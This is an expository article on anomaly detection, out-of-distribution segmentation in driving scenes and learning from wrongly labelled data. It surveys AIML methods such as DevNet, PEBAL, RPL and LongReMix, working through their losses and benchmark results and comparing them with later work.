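# Anomaly detection, robustness and reliable machine learning at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning

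## The institute and its 2021 review of deep anomaly detection

The Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) in Adelaide, South Australia, researches computer vision and machine learning, meaning software that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The University of Adelaide founded it in 2018, with Anton van den Hengel as first director. In 2026 the university merged with the University of South Australia to form Adelaide University, and the institute is now part of it. AIML hosts the Responsible AI Research Centre with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One of the themes on Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* page is AI that recognises when it knows too little to answer safely.

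A trained model gives an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Guansong Pang, who did much of the institute's early work on this problem, was a research fellow there from September 2018 to December 2021 and then left for Singapore, according to his CV from Singapore Management University, *Guansong PANG*. Gustavo Carneiro led much of the later work, on road scenes, wrong labels and medical images, and has since moved to the University of Surrey in England. The institute's *2023–2025 Research Outcomes and Impact* also records a $330,000 grant to Tat-Jun Chin for research on physical attacks, in which someone alters real objects so that a model misreads satellite images of them.

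### Terms and measures

An *anomaly* is a data item that differs markedly from most of the data, such as a fraudulent card payment among millions of honest ones. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a sheep on the road for a model trained only on cars and people. The two ideas overlap, but an anomaly need not be OOD. For example, fraud is still an anomaly for a bank whose training data contains plenty of it. *Distribution shift* is broader than either and means any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. A new hospital scanner can cause it by making every image slightly darker, even though no single image stands out.

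Most detectors give each input an *anomaly score*, which is higher when the input looks more abnormal, and let the user choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Researchers grade these scores with metrics such as AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Average precision (AP) averages precision, the share of alarms that are real anomalies, over all thresholds. FPR95 is the share of normal items flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalies.

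The choice of measure matters a great deal when anomalies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and a detector has an FPR95 of 5%. When it catches 95 of the frauds, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest payments, so only about one in six flagged payments is fraudulent. Yet its AUROC is at least 0.90, which looks excellent. AP makes the problem visible because it doesn't count the many honest payments that were correctly left unflagged.

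### What makes anomalies hard to learn

*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods based on neural networks and is the institute's best-known text on the subject. Pang, Chunhua Shen and van den Hengel wrote it in Adelaide with Longbing Cao of the University of Technology Sydney, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2021.

An ordinary classifier learns a class from many labelled examples that resemble one another. Anomalies offer neither the numbers nor the resemblance. They are rare, so labelled examples are few. They are varied: on surveillance video a robbery, a burglary and a traffic accident look nothing alike. And many are unknown until they happen, as with a new kind of network attack. Pang and colleagues draw from this six problems that they considered largely unsolved:

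1. Detectors miss many real anomalies and raise many false alarms.
2. An anomaly that is obvious in a few measurements can vanish among thousands, and items that depend on each other, such as successive readings or linked accounts, are harder still.
3. Labels are scarce. A method has to get a lot out of normal data or a handful of labelled anomalies, and should still catch kinds that the handful leaves out.
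4. Training data is dirty, with some wrong labels and with anomalies that nobody spotted among the unlabelled items.
5. Some anomalies show only in context, or only as a group. Each fake account in a network can look ordinary while the dense cluster they form does not.
6. A bare score gives no reasons. In fraud or crime detection the rare people whom a system flags may simply belong to a minority group, and a human checker needs to see why the score was high.

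The survey sorts methods into three families, according to how closely the neural network and the anomaly score are tied together.

In the loosest arrangement, the network only supplies features. A developer uses a network that already classifies photographs to turn each new image into a short list of numbers, then passes the list to an older detector that draws a boundary around the normal data. This is easy and takes little computation. But the network learned its features for some other purpose and may have discarded the detail that distinguishes an anomaly.

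Methods in the next family learn what normal data looks like. The standard example is the autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E squeezes an input x into a much shorter code and a decoder D rebuilds the input from it. Training adjusts both to keep the rebuilding error small across the data, and since most of the data is normal, the code ends up suited to normal items. The anomaly score is the error that remains:

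s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

If the decoder rebuilds an item with two measurements, (1.0, 2.0), as (1.1, 1.9), the squared differences add up to a score of 0.02. If an unusual item, (5.0, 2.0), comes back as (1.3, 2.1), the score is 13.7. However, the autoencoder is trained to compress data, not to detect anomalies. If the training data contains enough anomalies, it can learn to rebuild those too, and their scores fall. Other methods in the family apply the same logic with a different measure. Deep SVDD, for instance, trains a network to map normal items close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the score.

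In the last family, the network outputs the anomaly score itself and training works directly on that score, without a separate anomaly measure. The survey's most relevant example here is its authors' own work.

### DevNet

Pang, Shen and van den Hengel (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, started from a common situation. A bank has a mountain of unlabelled payments and a few dozen that customers have reported as fraud. Their method, DevNet, uses both. It assumes that the scores of normal items should look like draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the standard normal distribution. At each training step the program draws 5,000 numbers from that curve and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The deviation of an item with score φ(x) is then

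dev(x) = (φ(x) − μ) / σ

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = (1 − y) · |dev(x)| + y · max(0, a − dev(x))

where y is 1 for a labelled anomaly and 0 for anything else. The margin a is 5, so a labelled anomaly should score at least five standard deviations above the normal average.

With 5,000 draws, μ is almost exactly 0 and σ almost exactly 1, so the deviation is nearly equal to the score. A normal item scoring 0.3 has a loss of 0.3. An anomaly scoring 2 has a loss of 3, because it falls 3 short of the margin. An anomaly scoring 6 has no loss, and one scoring −1 has a loss of 6, so the largest losses come from anomalies that score below zero. Since the bank has no payments certified as honest, DevNet treats every unlabelled item as normal, even though a few are not. Each training batch is half labelled anomalies and half unlabelled items, so that the unlabelled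 items don't outnumber the few known frauds.

Pang and colleagues also say the scores are easy to interpret, since a bell curve gives the chance that a normal item scores above any given value. This is the weakest part of the paper. They give 1.96 as the score that a normal item exceeds 5% of the time, but for the upper tail alone the figure is about 1.64. More seriously, the loss pulls all normal scores towards the mean, and nothing in it makes them follow a bell curve. Anyone who wants a 5% false-alarm rate would have to measure it on real normal data, as with any other detector.

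The experiment itself was solid for its time. It covered nine public datasets, from 7,200 thyroid patients to 619,326 charity projects, including card fraud, network intrusions and malicious web addresses. For each one, the researchers kept 20% of the data for testing, mixed the unlabelled training data so that 2% of it was anomalous, and gave the methods just 30 labelled anomalies. The averages over ten runs and all nine datasets were:

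| Method | Basis of the score | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | learned directly | 0.916 | 0.574 |
| Deep SVDD, modified to use the labels | distance from a learned centre | 0.888 | 0.473 |
| REPEN | distance to neighbours in a learned space | 0.838 | 0.263 |
| Prototypical network | few-shot classifier | 0.750 | 0.270 |
| Isolation forest | random splits of the data, no labels | 0.708 | 0.140 |

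DevNet had the best AP on all nine datasets and the best AUROC on eight. It beat Deep SVDD, its closest rival, by 3% in AUROC and 21% in AP. DevNet's scores on the two measures diverged widely on a collection of celebrity photographs, where its AUROC was 0.951 but its AP was only 0.279. Pang and colleagues also varied the number of labelled anomalies from 5 to 120, and in several cases DevNet matched or beat its best rival with 75% to 88% fewer labels. Hiding more anomalies among the unlabelled items, up to 20%, worsened the performance of every neural method, though DevNet stayed ahead on average.

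The 30 labelled anomalies were drawn at random from the same pool as the test anomalies, so the main comparison does not test the paper's argument that DevNet should also catch previously unknown kinds. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, a 2021 follow-up, keeps the deviation loss and adds a way to learn from parts of an input.

### How the review has held up

The survey lists 30 representative algorithms and 21 public datasets with real anomalies. It does not rank the algorithms because, Pang and colleagues explain, the original papers tested them on such different data that a pooled analysis would be hard. They add that many of those papers used converted classification datasets, in which one class is treated as the anomaly. The survey's general conclusion that neural methods do substantially better than older ones on complex data therefore rests on results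 from separate studies.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), none of whom worked at AIML, supplied the missing comparison in *ADBench*. They ran 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, mostly tables of numbers, in 98,436 experiments, with each method at its default settings. Among the 14 methods that use no labels, none was statistically better than the rest, and two neural ones from the survey's own list, Deep SVDD and DAGMM, did worse than older, simpler methods. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because neural detectors have more settings to tune and no labels to tune them with. Neural networks have the least to offer on tables, and the survey's claim was mainly about images, video and other complex data. For tabular data such as a bank's spreadsheet, though, the ADBench results support trying the simple methods first.

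The same benchmark supported the survey's emphasis on using a few labelled anomalies. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods designed for partial labels beat the best method that used none. Their median AUROC was 0.756, against 0.608 for ordinary classifiers given the same labels. However, Han and colleagues also built artificial anomalies of known types, including some that are unusual only compared with their near neighbours. On these, an old neighbourhood method called LOF beat almost every method that used labels. This suggests that a good definition of an anomaly, when one is available, is more informative than a few labelled examples.

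By 2026 the picture had changed again. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, compared 36 algorithms on 61 datasets. Some of them had worked on ADBench, so this is a sequel more than a fresh pair of eyes, but it is equally independent of Adelaide. Their results on tables include DevNet, PReNet (a related method that Pang, Shen and van den Hengel helped to develop, which learns from pairs of items) and CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier made of decision trees. The figures are AP, with the rank among 16 methods in brackets:

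| Anomalies labelled | DevNet | PReNet | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.555 (1st) | 0.547 (2nd) | 0.521 (4th) |
| 10% | 0.666 (6th) | 0.676 (4th) | 0.715 (1st) |
| 50% | 0.713 (11th) | 0.721 (10th) | 0.842 (1st) |
| 100% | 0.722 (11th) | 0.729 (10th) | 0.883 (1st) |

The Adelaide methods were designed for few labels, and with 1% of anomalies labelled they took the top two places, seven years after the DevNet paper. With more labels, their performance levelled off while CatBoost kept improving. This may be partly because DevNet's default network is small, a size chosen because it worked best with 30 labels. The relative decline was much milder on images and text. DevNet came first on images with 10% of anomalies labelled and second on text at every level up to 50%. Every method in those tests used features from large pre-trained networks, which in effect combines the survey's first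 and last families of methods.

Yao and colleagues also lend some support to DevNet's casual treatment of unlabelled data. They deliberately corrupted labels and found that marking anomalies as normal, which DevNet does by design, generally did less damage than marking normal items as anomalies.

One of the survey's main predictions was that researchers would pre-train large models on unlabelled data to learn what normal looks like, then adjust them for particular detection tasks. Pang and colleagues thought the models might have to be specific to each field. For tables, the pre-training part came true, but in a form they did not describe. TabPFN and LimiX are general classifiers, pre-trained on a great many other tables and not designed for anomaly detection or a particular field. A user feeds in a new table with its few labelled anomalies, marks everything else as normal, and gets predictions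 with no further training. With five labelled anomalies, LimiX reached an AP of 0.641, against 0.578 for PReNet. The specialised methods kept up only when there was a single labelled anomaly. The general models' lead shrinks as the number of features grows.

Newer papers use such models as baselines. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) still compares against DevNet on 42 of the ADBench datasets, now alongside TabPFN. Detection without labels looks less settled. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) tests pre-trained detectors that score a new table without training on it, and individual results vary a lot. On a breast cancer dataset, the pre-trained OUTFORMER has an F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of anomalies caught) of 97.1 out of 100, compared with 96.9 for the older isolation forest. On a marketing dataset, it scores 49.0, while a method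 trained on that table scores 52.1. For images, Pang has pursued both predictions since leaving Adelaide. His publications listed by Singapore Management University include AnomalyCLIP, a 2024 method for finding anomalies in images with no examples from the task at hand, and another method that works from a few sample images.

The second part of the survey's third problem was to detect kinds of anomaly missing from the labelled examples, and results on it are poor. In 2020 its authors cited studies, some of them their own, in which neural detectors caught kinds of anomaly they had not seen in training, but they also warned that models fitted to a few labelled anomalies might fail on different ones. Yao and colleagues tested this by training on anomalies far from the normal data, then replacing a growing share of the test anomalies with unseen kinds closer to it. With no unseen kinds, DevNet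 and PReNet were among the best, ahead of the pre-trained models. At moderate shares of unseen kinds, they fell below both the pre-trained models and the decision-tree classifiers.

In one example, which used images of metal nuts with various defects, half of the test anomalies were of unseen kinds. DevNet gave high scores to the kinds of defect seen in training and scores near zero to the others, while LimiX detected both. This is unsurprising, because DevNet's loss function pushes the scores of known anomalies above 5 and pulls all other scores towards 0. It has no term for defects in neither group, so their scores depend entirely on how the network extrapolates.

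## Detecting unknown objects in driving scenes

A detector that gave unfamiliar objects near-zero scores, as DevNet did with unfamiliar defects, would be dangerous on a road, where nobody can list everything that might appear in front of a car. Driving systems commonly use semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Cityscapes, the usual training set, has 2,975 images of city streets for training and 19 classes, such as road, car and person. A network trained on it has no class for a rock, and may well label a grey one on asphalt as "road".

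The institute's two main methods for this problem, PEBAL and RPL, give each pixel an anomaly score as well as a class.

### Uncertainty and energy

The obvious approach is to flag pixels that the network classifies with low confidence. For each pixel, the network outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The method flags a pixel if its highest probability is low.

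In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) give two reasons to distrust uncertainty as a sign of an unknown object. Uncertainty is high near the boundary between two known classes, where many ordinary pixels lie, such as those of a distant bush. An unknown object may also lie far from any boundary, in which case the network confidently mislabels it.

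Softmax makes this worse because it depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, the logits (10, 1, 1) and (2, −7, −7) both give the first class a probability of 0.9998, although the second pixel matches every class much less well. The free energy keeps that information:

E = −log Σ exp(logit)

where the sum runs over the known classes. The first pixel has an energy of about −10 and the second about −2, and higher energy means a less familiar pixel. On its own this is only a modest help. On the validation images of one road benchmark, the energy of an unmodified network reached an AP of 16.1, against 4.6 for the softmax probability (road papers give AP as a percentage), and both had an FPR95 of about 40%. The network needs training that pulls the energies of familiar and unfamiliar pixels apart.

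### PEBAL

PEBAL, the method of Tian and colleagues, starts with a network that can already segment Cityscapes street scenes. It then uses outlier exposure, which means training a detector with unrelated objects that stand in for unknown anomalies. The researchers cut objects out of 297 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes. They excluded any COCO image that contained a Cityscapes class or an object from the test sets. An earlier method, Meta-OoD, had trained on whole COCO images, with no street in view. Pasting keeps familiar pixels around the strange object, as in a real scene.

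One part of the training acts directly on energy. A familiar pixel incurs a loss if its energy is above −12, and a pasted pixel incurs one if its energy is below −6. The loss is the square of the distance past the threshold. A pixel with logits (10, 1, 1) has an energy of −10, so its loss is 4 if it is road and 16 if it belongs to a pasted object. With logits (1, 1, 1), the energy is about −2.1, and the loss is about 98 for road and zero for a pasted object.

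The other part adds a class called "anomaly" to the known ones and teaches the network when to use it. This is abstention learning, and PEBAL adapts it from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, who treat classification as a horse race in which the gambler may keep some of the money. For a pixel of class y the loss is

L = −log(p_y + p_anomaly / a)

where each p is a probability and a is the penalty for abstaining. (The PEBAL paper prints logits inside the logarithm, but a logit can be negative. The Deep Gamblers loss uses probabilities, with a payoff in the place of the penalty.)

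In Deep Gamblers, the developer chooses a single penalty, a. PEBAL sets it separately for every pixel as a = E², where E is the pixel's energy. The pixel with logits (10, 1, 1) gets a penalty of 100, and the one with (1, 1, 1) gets 4.4. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.1 and the anomaly class 0.9, the loss is 2.2 under the first penalty and 1.2 under the second, so abstaining results in a lower loss where the energy is already high. In horse-race theory, with m classes and a fixed payoff, a gambler gains nothing by holding money back once the payoff exceeds m. By that rule, a penalty of 100 rules out abstention among the 19 Cityscapes classes, while 4.4 allows it.

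Two smaller terms push neighbouring pixels towards similar energies and keep high scores rare. Training changes only the last block of the network, which has 1.3 million parameters, whereas Meta-OoD trains 137 million. When the system is in use, the anomaly score is the energy, slightly blurred. The anomaly class affects this score only by shaping the logits during training.

In an ablation, the researchers retrained the model with parts missing, and the results support combining the energy loss with abstention. On the LostAndFound test set, AP was 70.24 with the energy loss alone and 72.73 with fixed-penalty abstention. Using both, with the penalty tied to energy, raised AP to 77.19, and adding the two smaller terms raised it to 78.29. FPR95 fell from 8.92% with the energy loss alone to 0.81% with the full method.

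The choice of stand-in objects mattered surprisingly little. Average AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound was 53.6 with a single randomly chosen COCO class, sometimes one unlikely to appear on a road, such as dining tables, compared with 58.8 with all the classes. This is more encouraging than DevNet's results on unseen defects. Pasting in objects apparently trains the network to assign low energy only to familiar content, more than it trains it to recognise what anomalies look like.

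### What the scores mean on a road

Tian and colleagues tested PEBAL on four main sets of images:

| Test set | Contents | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | small real obstacles on roads | 78.29 | 0.81% |
| Fishyscapes Static | objects pasted into Cityscapes images | 92.38 | 1.73% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | LostAndFound photographs with new labels | 44.17 | 7.58% |
| Road Anomaly | 60 internet photographs of animals, rocks and cones | 45.10 | 44.58% |

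The two Fishyscapes sets come from the benchmark that *Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019) introduced. The benchmark's test images are secret, so developers submit their code and the organisers run it.

PEBAL did best on Static, where the test images were made much like its training images. The gap between its two LostAndFound scores is more informative because both tests use photographs from the same source. The original test counts only the road surface and the obstacles on it, so normal pixels make up about 15% of the total. In the Fishyscapes version they make up roughly 80% and include the trees and buildings that detectors tend to mistake for anomalies. On this harder test, PEBAL's AP was only one point above the earlier SynBoost's 43.22, but its FPR95 was less than half as high.

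Even a false positive rate of 7.58% produces many false alarms. In an image of a million pixels, 1,000 of them anomalous, the threshold that catches 950 also flags about 75,700 normal pixels, or 80 for each correct one. Wrongly flagged pixels tend to cluster, so there would be far fewer false objects than false pixels, and a developer could raise the threshold and accept more misses. But a car that brakes for every clump of leaves is useless, and these scores don't measure how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

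Tian and colleagues also describe PEBAL as practical for self-driving systems because it needs 0.55 seconds per image, compared with 0.85 for Meta-OoD and 1.95 for SynBoost. This argument is weak because a car at 50 km/h travels 7.6 metres in 0.55 seconds, and the researchers measured that time on a powerful desktop graphics card. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) aim for 25 images per second, about 14 times faster than PEBAL.

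The paper acknowledges that PEBAL is less effective on Road Anomaly, its most varied test. The result there also depended heavily on the underlying network. With ResNet101 in place of WideResNet38, the same training gave an AP of 62.37 and an FPR95 of 28.29%.

### RPL

Yuyuan Liu, joint first author of PEBAL, helped lead the follow-up, *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022). It shows that PEBAL performs poorly outside cities. On country roads, PEBAL missed one obstacle altogether and flagged large areas of ordinary scenery in other images. Its AP was only 4.98 on the small-obstacle test of SegmentMeIfYouCan, another benchmark with secret test labels.

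They blame retraining the classifier, which shifts the boundaries between familiar classes, and the energy loss, which treats each pixel separately, so the network learns little about how unknown objects relate to their surroundings.

RPL therefore freezes the whole segmentation network and adds a side module. The early layers turn an image into features. In the original network a middle block processes these features, and a final block turns the result into logits. The new module receives the same features, and its output is added to that of the middle block:

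logits = final(middle(features) + module(features))

Training updates only the module. The system takes the ordinary class map from the original output and computes the anomaly score as the energy of the modified logits.

On familiar pixels, the training loss encourages the module to leave the frozen network's output unchanged. On pasted pixels, the loss is max(−E, 0), where E is the pixel's energy, multiplied by a small weight. Before weighting, the loss is 10 for an energy of −10, 2.1 for −2.1, and zero for anything above zero, so RPL keeps raising the energy of pasted pixels well past PEBAL's margin of −6. RPL has no matching energy term for familiar pixels, which far outnumber the pasted ones. Liu and colleagues argue that familiar pixels outweigh the anomalies in the older loss.

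The final ingredient is contrastive training, which deals with the change of scene. An extra layer turns the module's features for a pixel into a vector r, and the loss compares r with a vector p of the same kind (familiar or anomalous) and with vectors n of the other kind:

L = −log [ exp(r·p/τ) / (exp(r·p/τ) + Σ exp(r·n/τ)) ]

The constant τ is 0.1. If r·p is 0.8 and there is only one n, with r·n = 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If r·n rises to 0.9, r is closer to the wrong vector, n, than to p, and the loss rises to 1.31. The vectors p and n come from both the pasted street scenes and whole COCO photographs, so the module is trained on strange objects in kitchens and fields as well as on streets.

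On the secret tests the scores were as follows, with AP first and FPR95 second:

| Test set | Meta-OoD | PEBAL | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 86.55 / 8.55% | 92.38 / 1.73% | 95.96 / 0.52% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 29.96 / 35.14% | 44.17 / 7.58% | 53.99 / 2.27% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan AnomalyTrack (large objects, varied scenes) | 85.47 / 15.00% | 49.14 / 40.82% | 83.49 / 11.68% |
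| SegmentMeIfYouCan ObstacleTrack (small obstacles) | 85.07 / 0.75% | 4.98 / 12.68% | 85.93 / 0.58% |

Meta-OoD has a slightly better AP than RPL on AnomalyTrack, and GMMSeg beats RPL on Fishyscapes LostAndFound with 55.63. But RPL is the only one of the three methods in the table without a bad result, which matters more for a car that may drive anywhere than having the best score on one benchmark.

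The ablations suggest that both diagnoses were right. Contrastive training cut FPR95 on the AnomalyTrack validation images from 25.65% to 7.18%. Adding the RPL module to PEBAL raised its AP on the ObstacleTrack validation images from about 10 to 84, so much of PEBAL's poor performance there evidently came from where in the network the training took place. However, these validation sets contain only 10 and 30 images.

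PEBAL lowered ordinary segmentation accuracy on the Cityscapes test set by 1.27 points, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Tian and colleagues had reported a loss of 0.2 to 0.7 points. RPL caused no loss, as its design guarantees, but the guarantee covers only the class map. If a car treats every flagged pixel as unknown, false alarms still override correct road labels.

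### The leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

The best scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan are now about ten points higher than RPL's. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods, including its own, also called SAFe, which leads on ObstacleTrack with an AP of 95.5 and an FPR95 of 0.04%. UNO, which Delić also helped to develop, leads on AnomalyTrack with an AP of 96.3 and an FPR95 of 2.0%.

Like RPL, SAFe keeps its main networks frozen, but it needs no pasted objects. It takes features from DINOv3, a family of general image networks trained without labels, and estimates how likely those features are under each Cityscapes class. A second general model, SAM3, groups pixels into objects, and the scores are averaged within each object. SAM3 also finds everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and SAFe gives those pixels the lowest score in the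 image. This removes many false alarms over trees, but if SAM3 mistakes a rock for road, SAFe misses the rock. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image.

Progress on Fishyscapes is harder to track because recent papers often report results on its public validation images instead of the secret test. On the LostAndFound validation images, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AP of 69.5, up from 46.0 for the method it builds on. Delić and colleagues reached 89.1 by adding their SAM3 step to UNO. RPL scored 70.6 on the same images in 2022 but 54.0 on the secret test, and PEBAL dropped from 58.8 to 44.2. The newer methods would probably also score lower on the secret test.

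De Martino and colleagues name PixOOD as the leading method on LostAndFound, citing the review *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025). PixOOD compares each image patch with stored examples of the known classes. A version with a smaller network had an AP of 87.46 and an FPR95 of 1.81% under the usual rules, which count only the road area. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole frame, AP fell to 0.20 and FPR95 rose to 70.49%. Anomalies fill about 0.12% of these images, so random scores would have an AP of around 0.12. Some of the "false alarms" may be unfamiliar objects beside the road, since the test counts everything there as normal, but that can hardly explain a rate of 70%. An automatic system could search only the road if it can reliably find the road when an unknown object is in the way.

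The same work did largely solve the speed problem. On a small computer suitable for vehicles, PixOOD went from 4 images per second to 75. The test used images shrunk to 640 pixels across, whereas the LostAndFound scores come from images 2,048 pixels across.

### How stable the rankings are

PixOOD leads LostAndFound but comes last of the ten methods on AnomalyTrack. A newer and larger benchmark called ISSU reshuffles the order further. The table gives AP and FPR95 for methods trained on Cityscapes, using ISSU's single-image test of general anomalies:

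| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan AnomalyTrack | ISSU |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0% | 55.5 / 92.9% |
| SAFe | 95.9 / 4.1% | 32.1 / 16.9% |
| RbA | 94.5 / 4.6% | 56.4 / 80.7% |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3% | 11.4 / 73.7% |
| PEBAL | 49.1 / 40.8% | 48.3 / 64.9% |

UNO's FPR95, the false alarm rate at 95% detection, goes from the best in the table to the worst. SAFe has by far the lowest FPR95 and PEBAL the second lowest, but PEBAL has a higher AP than SAFe. False alarms also make segmentation worse. UNO's overlap score on ISSU is 68.1 for the known classes alone, but 12.0 once the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous pixels.

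Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern behind such reversals. They compared 22 anomaly scores on image classifiers, varying the network, the training method and how far the unfamiliar images were from the training data. With convolutional networks, the type used in PEBAL and RPL, energy was among the best scores for unfamiliar images close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better for images further away. With vision transformers, a newer type that compares all parts of an image with one another, most of the best scores measured how badly a feature fits the main directions of variation in the training data. Training with Deep Gamblers, one of the three methods tested, brought distance-based scores into the top group for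 the most remote images.

They then tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network from the geometry of its features, without using any unfamiliar images. They trained the predictor on one convolutional network and used it to shortlist about eight scores for another. The best score on the list came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best single score used throughout. Part of this gain comes from picking the best of about eight scores. For the middle distance, the average shortfall was 3.56 for the single score, 1.38 for a random list of the same length and 0.88 for the predicted list. On vision transformers and larger ImageNet classifiers, the predicted list did about as well as a random one.

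Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that their results may not carry over to segmentation, but the jump in PEBAL's performance on Road Anomaly after a change of network suggests a similar effect there. A developer who changes the network in a car would therefore need to retest the detector on roads like those where the car will drive.

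## Learning from wrong labels and estimating uncertainty

PEBAL and RPL were trained on Cityscapes, where people outlined every object by hand. Larger datasets often get their labels more cheaply, from search engines, crowdworkers or software that extracts them from radiology reports, and many of those labels are wrong. Pang and colleagues had listed this among the field's unsolved problems, and Gustavo Carneiro's group in Adelaide worked on it for several years.

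### How wrong labels do harm

A set of labels is *noisy* when some of them are wrong. In *closed-set* noise, the true class is one of the known classes, as when a dog is labelled "wolf" in a dataset of dogs and wolves. In *open-set* noise, the true class is outside the known classes, as when a horse is labelled "wolf" in the same dataset. Closed-set errors can be random, occur between similar classes (a truck labelled as a car), or depend on the individual image, as when a dog is mislabelled because it looks like a wolf.

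A neural network first fits patterns that many images share, and correct labels mostly follow those patterns. Random labelling errors don't, so the network can fit them only by memorising individual images, which happens later. *LongReMix* (Cordeiro, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2021) quotes results for a network trained without protection against wrong labels on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. With half of the labels randomised, accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 79.4%, then fell to 57.9% by the end of training. With 80% randomised, it fell from 62.9% to 26.1%.

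Most methods exploit this order. After a short warm-up, the program computes each training item's loss, which is high when the network disagrees with the label. It then fits two bell curves to all the losses, one for items that are probably clean and one for the rest. As an illustration, suppose the curves have means of 0.2 and 1.5, both with a spread of 0.3 and equal weight. The probability that an item with loss ℓ is clean is then

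P(clean) = exp(−(ℓ − 0.2)²/0.18) / [exp(−(ℓ − 0.2)²/0.18) + exp(−(ℓ − 1.5)²/0.18)]

For a loss of 0.6, this is 0.411 / (0.411 + 0.011), or about 0.97.

DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi published in 2020, is the standard method of this kind, and the Adelaide group built on it. It keeps the labels of the low-loss items and replaces the others with the network's predictions. It then blends pairs of images and their labels, so the network might train on a mixture of 70% deer and 30% truck. Two networks train side by side, and each selects the clean items for the other.

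Low loss is only a proxy for a correct label. In the example above, the method gives a correctly labelled but difficult image with a loss of 1.0 a probability of only 0.10 of being clean, so it discards a label that is especially useful for training. When labelling errors depend on the image, the method can also keep wrong labels. If a dog looks like a wolf, the network easily learns the label "wolf", and the loss is low.

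### LongReMix and ScanMix

When most labels are wrong, losses also fluctuate from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. In its first stage, LongReMix therefore accepts an item only if it looks clean in five consecutive epochs. Suppose half of the labels are wrong, and a correct label passes each check with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. After one check, 73% of the accepted labels are correct. After five independent checks, 99% of the accepted labels are correct, but only a third of all the correct labels are left.

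In practice, the checks are not independent, because if the network misjudges an item once, it will probably do so again. On CIFAR-10 with 90% of labels randomised, using five epochs instead of one raised the share of accepted labels that were correct from 58.6% to 75.5%. The share of all correct labels that were accepted fell from 92.2% to 84.6%, but final accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.4%. With 80% randomised, the accepted set was already 94% correct with one epoch, and using five did not improve accuracy.

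(A 90% rate here means that the program redraws 90% of the labels from all ten classes, so about 19% of labels are still right. The formula printed in the paper leaves the true class out of the draw. At 90% that would spread the labels evenly over the classes, and there would be nothing to learn from.)

The second stage retrains from scratch, using the largest high-confidence set from the later epochs of the first stage. Those items count as clean throughout, and LongReMix adds other low-loss items during training. It also reuses clean items to make as many blends per epoch as there are images in the whole dataset. DivideMix makes only as many blends as it has clean items, which leaves little training when clean items are few. The two stages take about twice as long as DivideMix.

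The table gives test accuracy in percent. The CIFAR results are from the best epoch, and the last four rows use real label errors from the web.

| Training data | Unprotected network | DivideMix | LongReMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 79.4 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% random | 42.7 | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% between similar classes | 85.0 | 93.4 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 90% random | 10.1 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
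| Red Mini-ImageNet, 40% wrong | 42.7 | 46.7 | 50.7 |
| Red Mini-ImageNet, 80% wrong | 29.8 | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| Food-101N (photographs of dishes) | 81.4 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Clothing1M (shop photographs, about 40% wrong) | 69.2 | 74.8 | 74.4 |

DivideMix had already achieved most of the improvement over an unprotected network. Cordeiro and colleagues say that LongReMix is generally at least three standard deviations ahead of its competitors, but this holds for only about half of the comparisons on the CIFAR tests. At 90% noise on CIFAR-10, LongReMix leads ELR+, another rival, by 1.2 points, while the standard deviation is 2.7 points. In a separate experiment on the same dataset and noise level, the repeated blending alone reached 85.3%, and adding the second stage lowered this to 82.0%.

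The best-epoch figures are also optimistic because choosing that epoch requires correctly labelled test images. With 49% of the affected labels moved to a similar class, LongReMix reached 84.4% at its best epoch but averaged 77.8% over the last ten. A user with only noisy labels could easily get the lower figure.

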